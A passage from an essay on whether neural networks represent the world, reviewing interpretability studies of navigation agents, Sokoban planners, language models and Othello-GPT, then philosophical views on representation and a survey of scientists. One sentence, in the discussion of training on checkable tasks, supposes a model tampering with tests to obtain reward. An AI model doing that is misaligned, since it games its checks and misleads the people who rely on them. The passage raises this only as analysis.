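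To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second blind agent after the first had reached its goal. The second agent had to get from the same start to the same goal. It achieved 85.0 per cent efficiency by taking shortcuts and leaving out the first agent's detours. It did equally well in the opposite direction, so the memory was not just a list of moves to repeat.

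Second agents that received an empty memory, or one produced by an untrained network on the same path, were about 13 points less efficient. Their efficiency was still about 72 per cent, well above the first agent's 62.9, so the contents of the memory account for only about 13 of the 22 points gained.

The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory. They scored each plan by dividing the overlap between the predicted and actual free space by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. The network could often predict a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed, although this also depends on knowing what houses are usually like. Positions on detours were harder to recover than those on the rest of the path, which suggests that the memory mainly holds what helps the agent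 reach its goal.

Some of this evidence is causal, since restricting the memory harms the first agent and the right memory helps the second. But the second agent had been trained to read such memories, so its shortcuts show that the information is usable without showing that the first agent used it as a map. The floor plans are correlational evidence. A more direct test would be to move one wall in the memory and check whether the agent makes the corresponding detour.

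The memory meets the condition of decoupling, since it carries information about walls the agent isn't touching. There is no sign that the agent compares routes before setting out. The researchers also found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suggest that maps develop only when the task has no easier solution.

### Predicting a game and playing it

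Many reinforcement learning agents are "model-free", meaning they have no separate component for predicting their surroundings. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites the blind agents as evidence that such systems can still develop something like an internal map.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for a world model in the part of a Crafter-playing agent that estimates future reward. They changed one feature of the observed situation at a time, recorded how the estimate changed, and concluded that a world model had formed. However, they changed the input and not the activations, so the agent could have memorised values for many situations, like the heating controller with a list.

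*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) edited the internal states of two networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, that learn to predict the games Breakout and Pong. Probes could read the game state almost linearly, and the interventions gave correlations above 0.95. This is causal evidence of use, but only in prediction, because these networks simulate the game for another system to play.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

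In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A model-free network called DRC plays the game well. Its three layers have 32 activations for each square of the board, and it runs through them three times before every move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC network on 250 million moves and looked for plans inside it.

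Researchers trained linear probes on a network that plays a box-pushing game. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Probes that read only the network's 32 activations for a square did far better than probes that read the visible board at that square, even when those also read the surrounding squares. Across the whole board, the probes' answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

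The network improves these routes before it acts. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes, the decoded plan came to predict the agent's later actions more accurately. Some plans began with an obvious route that wouldn't work and changed to a longer one. During training, plans became decodable at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time.

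To test whether the agent uses the plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate movement at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of successful edits over 200 levels of each type, with random directions of similar size for comparison.

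| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Success rates for random directions varied widely, but the overall difference is clear. The researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step, which may have blocked the short route, but they marked only the start of the long route, and the network had to compute the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route.

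In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found the plans in a similar network without probes. A channel has one activation for each square, and they found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of a path. In a "right" channel for boxes, for example, a high activation at a square means that a box there will move right. Some channels hold moves that will happen much later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one of these channels stores the second push until the first is over.

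Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step, while leaving the board in view, reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3 per cent. The researchers also tried to change the agent's next move in 10,000 situations by editing channels according to their labels. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time for channels that hold box movements and 53.2 per cent for those that hold agent movements, partly because the agent-movement channels have no effect while the agent is pushing a box.

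The network's weights show how it builds a plan. Suppose a box is on square 3 of an empty row and its target is on square 7. The network first activates the "right" channel at square 3, where the box starts, and at square 6, next to the target. One group of weights then copies the activation forwards from 3 to 4, and another copies it backwards from 6 to 5, which completes the path. Negative activations stop the path at a wall, and the same weights can copy them back along the path to remove a dead end.

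These weights are part of a dynamic homomorphism that the network itself carries out. Pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, and the weights for "right" extend the plan by one square in the same direction. They also respond to which squares are adjacent, so the plan depends on a relation among states and not just on each state separately. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let longer paths remain stable.

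Of all these networks, the Sokoban players come closest to meeting the conditions for a structural representation. Their plans concern future moves, and editing the plans changes what the agent does. But the board stays in view, so the experiments don't show that the network could plan from memory alone. The designers also gave each layer the same layout as the board, so the match between squares and positions in the network existed before training. The blind agents, by contrast, had to learn any spatial structure in their memories.

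The five-step test also requires a distorted map to produce particular errors. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 changes how far a path can extend, but not where it leads. One could instead alter the weights for "right" so that they extend a plan two squares at a time. If the network uses these weights as a model of pushing, it should then plan routes that push boxes through walls one square thick.

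## Models trained on text and on game moves

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model gets no direct information about the things its text describes. It receives a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns by predicting missing ones. Its activations can match the world only through text. Researchers have found many such matches, some very accurate. But text has its own structure, and a network may be able to predict words well by matching that structure alone.

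### Colours, places and dates

People find orange more like red than like blue. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for the same pattern in three models trained only on text: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They placed each colour word at the average position of the samples that people had used it for. They then ran the 18 most common words through the models in short sentences such as "the skirt is red", and checked whether words with similar activation vectors also stood for similar colours.

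In BERT's best layer, the rank correlation was 0.24. This means that if we pick two pairs of colours at random, the pair that is more alike in the activations is also more alike in the colour space about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A linear map from the activations to the colour space did better, explaining about three quarters of the variation in the colours' positions, even after subtracting what the same method could explain with shuffled colours.

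Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 language models. They ran the names of places and events through each model and trained linear probes to read coordinates or dates from the activations at the end of each name. The results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, were:

| Names | Number of names | Property | Variation explained |
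|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 91.1% |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 86.4% |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 35.9% |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 83.5% |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 88.5% |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 74.6% |

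A probe could score well on places around the world even if the model contained no map. If the model recorded only which country each place was in, the probe could learn to put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each target place, they measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position was. For the largest model, this error rose from 7 per cent to 16 per cent when the target's country was left out, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. They regard this as weak evidence that the model has learned more than a list of countries.

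### The same shapes from word counts

Some of this geometry follows from counting which words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it for simple models that give each word one fixed vector. Let $P_{ij}$ be how often words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be how often each occurs at all. Such a model learns from the quantity

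$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

This is 0 if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if three times as often, and −1 if a third as often. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors comes to match $M_{ij}$.

Suppose each season's name occurs near itself at three times the chance rate, near the names of neighbouring seasons at the chance rate, and near the name of the opposite season at a third of the chance rate. The dot products must then be 1, 0 and −1, respectively. The vectors $(1,0)$ for spring, $(0,1)$ for summer, $(-1,0)$ for autumn and $(0,-1)$ for winter satisfy this and lie on a circle in the right order, although the model used only word co-occurrence counts.

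Karkada and colleagues prove a general version, in which the coordinates of word vectors are waves if the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the interval between the times they name. The months then form a closed loop, and historical years form an open curve. A linear probe can recover a date by adding up enough of these waves, and the same reasoning applies to places on a map. The predicted shapes fit word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those among major and minor chords.

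Word counts do nearly as well as language models on colour too. Abdou and colleagues found that vectors built from counts of the words within three places of each colour term scored 0.71 on the linear map, while BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.76 and 0.78. The counts did somewhat worse on the rank correlation, at 0.17.

The circle of months reflects facts about the year as well as facts about text. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together, the circle still appeared in vectors of 1,000 dimensions, because so many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" more often with "August", so the months' positions can be recovered from the other words that occur near them. Text has these patterns because the year affects what people write about. The circle's match with the year is therefore not a coincidence, but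 it would exist whether or not the model used the circle to reason about time. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that models do use it, for instance to work out which month comes five months after November.

### From a country to its capital

Williams argues that a match between a model's states and the world doesn't show that the states represent the world, because the match may be a by-product. A model's states could match patterns in the use of colour words, and those patterns could match the colours. The states would then match the colours too, even if only the match with word use helped the model. Williams therefore applies Shea's two conditions: the model must be sensitive to the relations among its states, and the match must be relevant to the model's success.

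His evidence for causal sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT2-Medium a prompt that stated the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. Decoding the model's top prediction after each layer gave "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" at layer 19. The change came from a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately and adds the result to that vector.

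The researchers saved the vector that this layer had added. They ran the model on a meaningless prompt that repeated the words "table mug free China", and replaced the output of several late feed-forward layers with the saved vector. "Beijing" became the model's top prediction, although the prompt did not mention capitals. Across the countries tested, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third, and it ranked first in 21.3 per cent of cases. In about 37 per cent, the intervention had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues think this is because the model had barely learned the capitals of less familiar countries. Only 4 per cent of cases showed no real effect when they used the corresponding vector for putting a word in capital letters.

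Williams speculates that the model computes the offset from "France" to "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". The experiments don't show this, because adding a fixed vector doesn't require comparing two states. The method does depend on how the states are arranged, since the same vector can lead from Poland to Warsaw and from China to Beijing only if capitals lie in roughly the same direction from their countries. But a thermostat also depends on the order of its bimetallic strip's positions without comparing them. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the arrangement matters than that later layers respond to it as a relation.

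### What a language model's task is

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used an imaginary octopus to argue that text alone can't teach a system what words mean. The octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in place of the other. It can send suitable signals about coconuts, but it can't connect them to coconuts. Structural theories seem to answer this argument, since internal states can match coconuts without any contact with them. Williams points out that the problem returns when we ask what the match explains. If the octopus's only task is to send likely signals, a match with the patterns in the signals may explain all its success.

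He identifies a language model's task from its training, as Shea's account of task functions suggests. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in existing text, rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model with only pre-training still succeeds at its task when it answers "Warsaw", although the same answer would be a failure if its task were to give true answers.

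Many models go through further training on human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide changes to the model. Williams argues that this training can give a model the task of giving true answers, because raters may reject an answer for being false. This seems right for subjects the raters know well. Where they are often mistaken, the training gives the model a different task by rewarding answers that people believe.

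The argument changes again for models trained by reinforcement on tasks with checkable outcomes, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. A program that fails its tests earns no reward, even if its text is likely or a rater would like it. A state that matches the value a variable will have when the program runs could therefore help explain why the model succeeds at the task it was trained on. But this argument only supports attributing content that affects whether the output passes the checks. Training on programs gives no new reason to think that the states for colour words represent colours. If a model can get the reward by tampering with the tests, the training may reward passing them rather than writing a program that works.

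Using tools makes a model's situation less like the octopus's. Williams limits his argument to text-bound models and sets aside systems such as SayCan, in which a language model directs a robot that can fetch a sponge to clean up a spilled drink. If a model books a journey to a Polish ministry that has moved to Kraków but sends the traveller to Warsaw, the trip fails, regardless of what most people write about the capital. On Shea's account, however, access to tools doesn't by itself create a new task function. The results must also affect the model's later behaviour or survival, for example through further training or a decision to keep using the model.

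Even a model trained only to predict text might use facts about the world as an intermediate step. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the correct capital and then change it. Williams proposes testing this by adjusting the activations once to match real capitals more closely and once to match the statistics of city names. These can differ, since "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". If matching the real capitals improves performance more, the model exploits that match. For a model with only pre-training, better performance means more probable text, even if the experiment concerns geography.

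A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to this test. They used a probe to find directions for latitude and longitude in two models, then pushed the states for cities away from their correct coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the country each city was in, which is good evidence that the states affect the models' answers. But Williams notes that the researchers didn't test the competing match with word statistics, and that they scored the models on whether their answers were true, although neither model had been trained on human feedback.

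### Counting characters along a curve

Some text has a fixed line width, so a model that predicts it must also predict the line breaks. The by-product problem hardly arises here, because the right place for a line break depends on the number of characters in the text itself. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. The model receives tokens with no label for their length. It must add up the characters in the current line, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. On passages wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it predicted line breaks reliably by the third line.

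The character counts lie on a twisting curve, even though a linear probe explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count. The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, and found that six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the averages. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) similarly fits a curve to the release dates of songs, books and films in a Llama 2 model. Such curves are manifolds, which are shapes that look flat or straight in any small enough region.

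Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also tested a passage with lines of up to 50 characters, where the current line had 42 and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing the average vector for 42 with the average vectors for other counts changed whether the model started a new line.

The comparison between count and width takes place in attention, the operation by which a transformer (the usual design for language models) brings in information from earlier tokens. It turns the vector at the current token into a query and the vectors at earlier tokens into keys. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, and copies most from the tokens with the highest products. Simplify the curve to a circle, and let each extra character turn the vector by an angle $\alpha$. If an attention head (one of several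 such operations in a layer) turns the vector for count $i$ by a further $\alpha\epsilon$, its dot product with the vector for width $k$ is

$$\cos(\alpha(i+\epsilon-k))$$

The head responds most strongly when the line width $k$ exceeds the character count $i$ by $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 5$, the response peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If the count and the width were each represented by a single number, their product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

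Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that align the two curves almost perfectly, with different values of $\epsilon$. Several heads are necessary because one head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, while the heads' combined output distinguished the two counts. Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

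Attention compares vectors, which is the sort of operation that Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, thinks a structural representation needs. Distances between vectors carry information, but it is only implicit until some operation acts on the distances. Mallory contrasts attention with a recurrent network, the type that the blind agents used, which has no built-in operation for comparing vectors. The contrast shouldn't be drawn too sharply, since the weights of a recurrent network can learn to subtract one stored number from another. Attention makes comparison easy, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular distance matters.

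The mechanism also makes errors that fit the explanation. In lists of changes to computer code, a doubled @ sign can mark where to start counting. When the researchers inserted this sign into ordinary text without changing the length of the line, attention heads that normally attended to the previous line break also attended to the sign, and the model no longer predicted the break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. A wrong count thus explains a specific mistake, as a misrepresentation should. Researchers could test this further by distorting the spacing along part of the curve and predicting which lines the model would break too early.

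### Othello-GPT and the implied board

A board game is a simpler test than a language because researchers know its complete state after every move. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move, and the researchers gave it no information about the board or the rules.

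A non-linear probe could read which squares were black, white or empty from the Othello model's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to change a disc's colour, the model's predictions changed to match the edited board. This is evidence that the model uses the encoded board to choose moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) then showed that a linear probe was enough if its labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so these labels suit its task better. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports accuracies of up to 99 per cent in matching the states of seven language models trained on the game to the board without supervision.

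According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work describes a two-step procedure in which the model updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. The LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) questioned how general this procedure is, arguing that the model works out the board with many separate rules, each of which covers only certain positions. This suggests that the model might fail where its rules don't apply, though it doesn't show that the board is absent. The edits changed individual squares, so they didn't test whether the model uses relations among its states.

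Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network's outputs reflect a coherent model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always predicted legal turns, but they often failed a check that the same turns should be legal after any two routes that end at the same junction. The street map reconstructed from their predictions contained streets that don't exist and couldn't be built as shown. Forcing the networks to take detours also made them much worse at reaching the destination. By contrast, an Othello model trained on random games did well on similar checks.

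In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, then trained it a little further to predict the forces on them. The predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formulas that best fitted them differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The paper also offers an explanation for some errors in Othello models. When trained further to draw the board, these models sometimes drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves doesn't require a model to distinguish between such boards, so training on that task does little to teach it the difference.

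These results count against the claim that a network needs an accurate model of whatever produced its data to predict well. They don't rule out more local structure. A network might have an accurate map of a few streets, or encode an orbit well enough to predict the rest of it without encoding the force.

### Structure formed in context and left unused

A language model can also form new structure while it reads a prompt, without any change to its weights. Suppose that unrelated words such as "city" and "wing" have places on a hidden grid, and the prompt lists the words in the order of a random walk, in which each step goes to a neighbouring square. As the walk gets longer, the activations for neighbouring words move closer together, until their layout resembles the grid. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether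 models can use this layout. One of their measures of how well it fits is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. A lower value means neighbours are closer together compared with all pairs. For three words in a row with states at 0, 1 and 2, the value is 2/6, or 0.33. If the last two words swap states, it rises to 5/6, or 0.83.

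The researchers tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model. The models could usually continue a walk with a valid word when the walk was part of their own partly written answer. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a separate reply. The activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases, so the models probably formed the layout both times but had trouble using it in the second case.

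In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On a grid of 16 squares, the models reached about 40 per cent accuracy. For a rule of one step down, randomly choosing a neighbour from the walk would give about 30 per cent. Some models scored above 75 per cent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so these models could learn the rule when given a usable description of the grid. The layout in the activations was also less accurate when the words appeared in the examples than when they appeared in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the structure largely inert, meaning it can be read from the activations but helps little with the new task.

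They also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models did nearly perfectly when the prompt described the grid. None of these models' activations were available, so the failures could come from poor internal structure, from not using it, or from both. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results for the open models still show that a geometric match can easily exist without guiding a task that needs it.

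### The cases against the criteria

In this table, "not shown" means that the experiments described above don't settle the question.

| Case | Match with the target | Evidence that the states affect output | Use of relations among states | What the match explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour words | Modest in similarity, stronger with a linear map | Not shown | Not shown | Possibly nothing beyond the match with word statistics |
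| Places | Close worldwide, poor within New York | Pushing coordinates away harms answers about countries | Not shown | Unclear without a test of the match with word statistics |
| Countries and capitals | Roughly the same offset for many pairs | The added vector often promotes the right capital, but has no real effect in 37% of cases | The method relies on the offset, but nothing need compare the states | Likely text or true answers, depending on training |
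| Line length | Close | Changing the count changes line breaks | Attention compares count with width | Correct line breaks |
| Othello board | Close | Editing a disc changes the predicted moves | Not shown | Legal moves, though these don't always require the exact board |
| Taxi routes | Incoherent street map | Not shown | Not shown | Legal turns don't depend on an accurate overall map |
| Words on a hidden grid | Close in the open models | Little effect on later tasks | Largely absent in later tasks | Little of the performance on later tasks |

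## Whether representation is a fact about the network or a way of describing it

Two researchers could agree about every experiment on Othello-GPT, including which edits to its activations change which moves, and still disagree about whether those activations represent the board. Realists think the answer is a fact that doesn't depend on who is looking. Others treat "represents" as a useful way of describing the network, and some of them think philosophers should stop trying to define it. Most experiments would have the same results whichever view is right. The choice between these views matters more when someone claims that a language model believes one thing and says another.

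### The realist position

Realists hold that a state has its content because of its structure, its causal role and its history. Shea's account is realist, so if a rat's place cells meet his conditions, they represented places before anyone recorded from them. For realists, representational explanations succeed simply because they describe something real.

Poldrack's *The physics of representation* defends realism about representation, including in artificial networks. His example is a grey-scale photograph of his cat wearing a hat. It has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible levels each, so there are $256^{1{,}542{,}984}$ possible images of that size, far too many for any system to memorise a response to each. Yet by 2019 an image-recognition tool gave "cat" a probability of 99.5 per cent, though it had almost certainly never encountered a cat in a hat. Poldrack concludes that any system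 that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world, and he thinks these states meet Ramsey's job description challenge.

The argument rules out pure memorisation, but a network can be suited to the world without representing it. Many image networks apply the same weights to every part of a picture, which helps because a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. The wiring builds in this fact, so no activation has to represent it. The argument also doesn't determine what any particular state represents.

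The harder problem for realists is determining which of several related features a response represents. The brain's fusiform face area responds strongly to faces, but in a 1999 study it also responded when bird-watchers saw birds and car experts saw cars. Nearly everyone is an expert on faces, so the area could represent faces or whatever a person has learned to tell apart. Poldrack describes statistical models that estimate each feature's separate contribution, but these models can compare only the features that researchers thought to include.

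Shea would ask which match best explains the system's success, and he accepts that several may tie. A realist can accept some ties, since forests exist independently of observers even though no exact number of trees makes a forest. This reply is strongest when the candidates are nearly the same. It is weaker when they differ over what counts as an error. If a bird-watcher's face area responded to a bird, for example, the response would be an error on one candidate and correct on another.

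### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett's position lies between realism and the view that representations are useful fictions. In his terms, we take the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it and assuming it will act rationally on them. For example, we can often predict a chess program's move this way without knowing its code. In his 1991 article "Real Patterns", Dennett argued that such attributions can pick out something real. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item.

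One of his examples is the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. A "glider" is a group of five squares that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but someone who knows about gliders can predict much of what will happen without computing every square.

We can apply this test to the invented railway network. Suppose we already have a list of 1,000 questions and want to record its answers, each of which is a choice between two stations. Writing them all down takes 1,000 bits. We could instead record a map of the line and then list the answers that the map gets wrong. If the map takes $m$ bits and gets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers wrong, the total is about

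$$m + 1000\left[\varepsilon\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

A 475-bit map that gets 3 per cent of cases wrong takes 669 bits in total, including the exceptions, so it captures a real pattern. For an untrained network that agreed with the map only half the time, the exceptions alone would take 1,000 bits. This test is stricter than the condition in Virgo and colleagues' theorem, which allows an observer to attribute beliefs to a doorstop. The stricter test rules out those beliefs because "it stays where it is" is shorter and predicts the doorstop just as well.

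A cruder 200-bit map that gets 10 per cent wrong also totals 669 bits. Dennett accepts that two patterns can tie like this, and thinks there may then be no further fact about which is right.

The main objection to Dennett's view is that systems with the same behaviour can work differently. For example, one heating controller uses a formula and the other uses a list, but their behaviour contains the same patterns. Dennett's test can tell them apart if we also apply it to activations and to the effects of edits. Extended this way, his view comes close to realism, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about ties between competing descriptions.

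### Egan's gloss

In *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan agrees with realists that internal states cause behaviour, but she treats their content as a gloss, a comment we add for practical reasons. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she denies that any special relation has to hold between a state and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.

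She argues, according to *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025), that the mathematical function a state computes is enough to explain the capacity. The unit in the walker's network adds 0.21 to its activation for each kilometre. In another machine, the same unit could add up litres of water in a tank. It would compute the same sum, and the word "kilometres" would only help a reader relate that sum to walking.

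However, the sum alone can't explain why the walker gets home. It helps only because the activation rises with distance along the road. Egan can add this fact to the explanation without calling it content. The same kind of fact explains errors. Suppose the network estimates distance by counting steps, and the walker takes shorter steps in snow. The network adds correctly, but its activation ends up too high and the walker turns off too early. A gloss can describe this as misrepresentation, but the mismatch between activation and distance is what explains the early turn.

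A realist will answer that content consists of this match together with the purpose it serves. The question is then whether the purpose belongs to the system or to the person describing it. A network's training objective is a fact about its history, regardless of a researcher's interests. This favours the realist, at least where the objective is clear.

*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues that content has a real explanatory role in some areas of cognitive neuroscience. In *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, Hutto and Myin argue that if talk of representations is just convenient labelling, the main reason for positing representations disappears, and we should conclude that some thinking has no content at all.

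Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call Egan's realism about vehicles and her pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows". The tension is visible in neural networks, where researchers often identify a vehicle by its content. For example, they pick out a direction in activation space because it separates boards with a black disc on a certain square from boards without one. If the content is only a gloss, something else has to distinguish that direction from all the others, perhaps its effects on later layers.

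### What representational talk is for

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that talk of representation helps scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another. He rejects the assumption that representational explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain. Philosophers notice that these explanations are common and often successful, make that assumption, and then ask how to define the property. Richmond thinks this is the wrong question to start with.

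He gives the example of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculates astronomical relationships. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin in a slot, as representing an irregularity in the Moon's motion. From this description they can work out what movement the part should produce if their model is right. Neuroscientists do something similar with a mouse that takes an efficient route home. They use the geometric relation between the distances and directions it has travelled and the route back as a first model of what the mouse's brain does.

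Chemero's challenge is to say what representational talk adds to the equations. A good answer is that it may help scientists find them, even if it adds nothing to the finished equations. Richmond thinks representational talk is of little help with the governor, which we can understand without it. It is most useful for complex systems whose abilities concern something outside them.

Richmond also gives errors a smaller role than realists do. A person may fail to recognise a face because they are tired, and a model of face recognition can leave out such lapses, much as a mineralogist ignores flaws in a crystal. But people often see faces in electrical outlets, and scientists can learn something about how the brain works from this pattern of error. To call a response a misrepresentation is to say that it departs from the model, and scientists then decide whether to study it.

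None of this makes Richmond an anti-realist about brains or theories. He points out that an ecologist can be right that a fish population changed because there were fewer trees, even though biologists have no agreed definition of "fish" or "tree". But a realist can ask why the strategy works better for some systems than for others. Thinking about the board helped researchers find plans in the Sokoban network, while Beer found nothing in his circle-catching agent that stood for width. The obvious explanation is that the Sokoban network has states that match the board and guide its moves, which is close to what Shea requires. Richmond could accept this and still doubt that calling those conditions the definition of representation adds to what we know.

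### A survey of researchers

If scientists shared a clear notion of representation, philosophers could try to define it. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, used a survey to test whether scientists share one. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. The survey was completed by 736 people, and after exclusions the analysis covered neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

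Participants read short accounts of experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, for instance of faces. They then rated six descriptions of the response on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three were that it represented, identified or was about the stimulus. The others were that it responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it. There were four studies:

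| What the account described | Result |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | Made very little difference |
| A response to faces only, or to faces and houses | Psychologists were readier to say "represents" when the response was to faces only; the effect for neuroscientists was not significant |
| A correlation alone, or also a role in a wider network | No detectable effect on "represents" |
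| An area for faces that responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation; philosophers were less reluctant |

In Favela and Machery's studies, the great majority of participants said that cognition involves representations. But in the first study, their average answer on whether the brain "represents" the stimulus was "neither agree nor disagree", with answers clustered around the middle rather than split into two opposing camps. Participants were more willing to say that the brain responded to the stimulus or carried information about it. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept is probably imprecise and that scientists should consider reforming or eliminating it.

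A neutral answer may have been sensible, since a correlation with faces doesn't settle whether an area represents them. But this doesn't explain why the area's role in a wider network made no detectable difference to the answers. The result on misrepresentation is weaker evidence of confusion, because a single response to a house could be noise.

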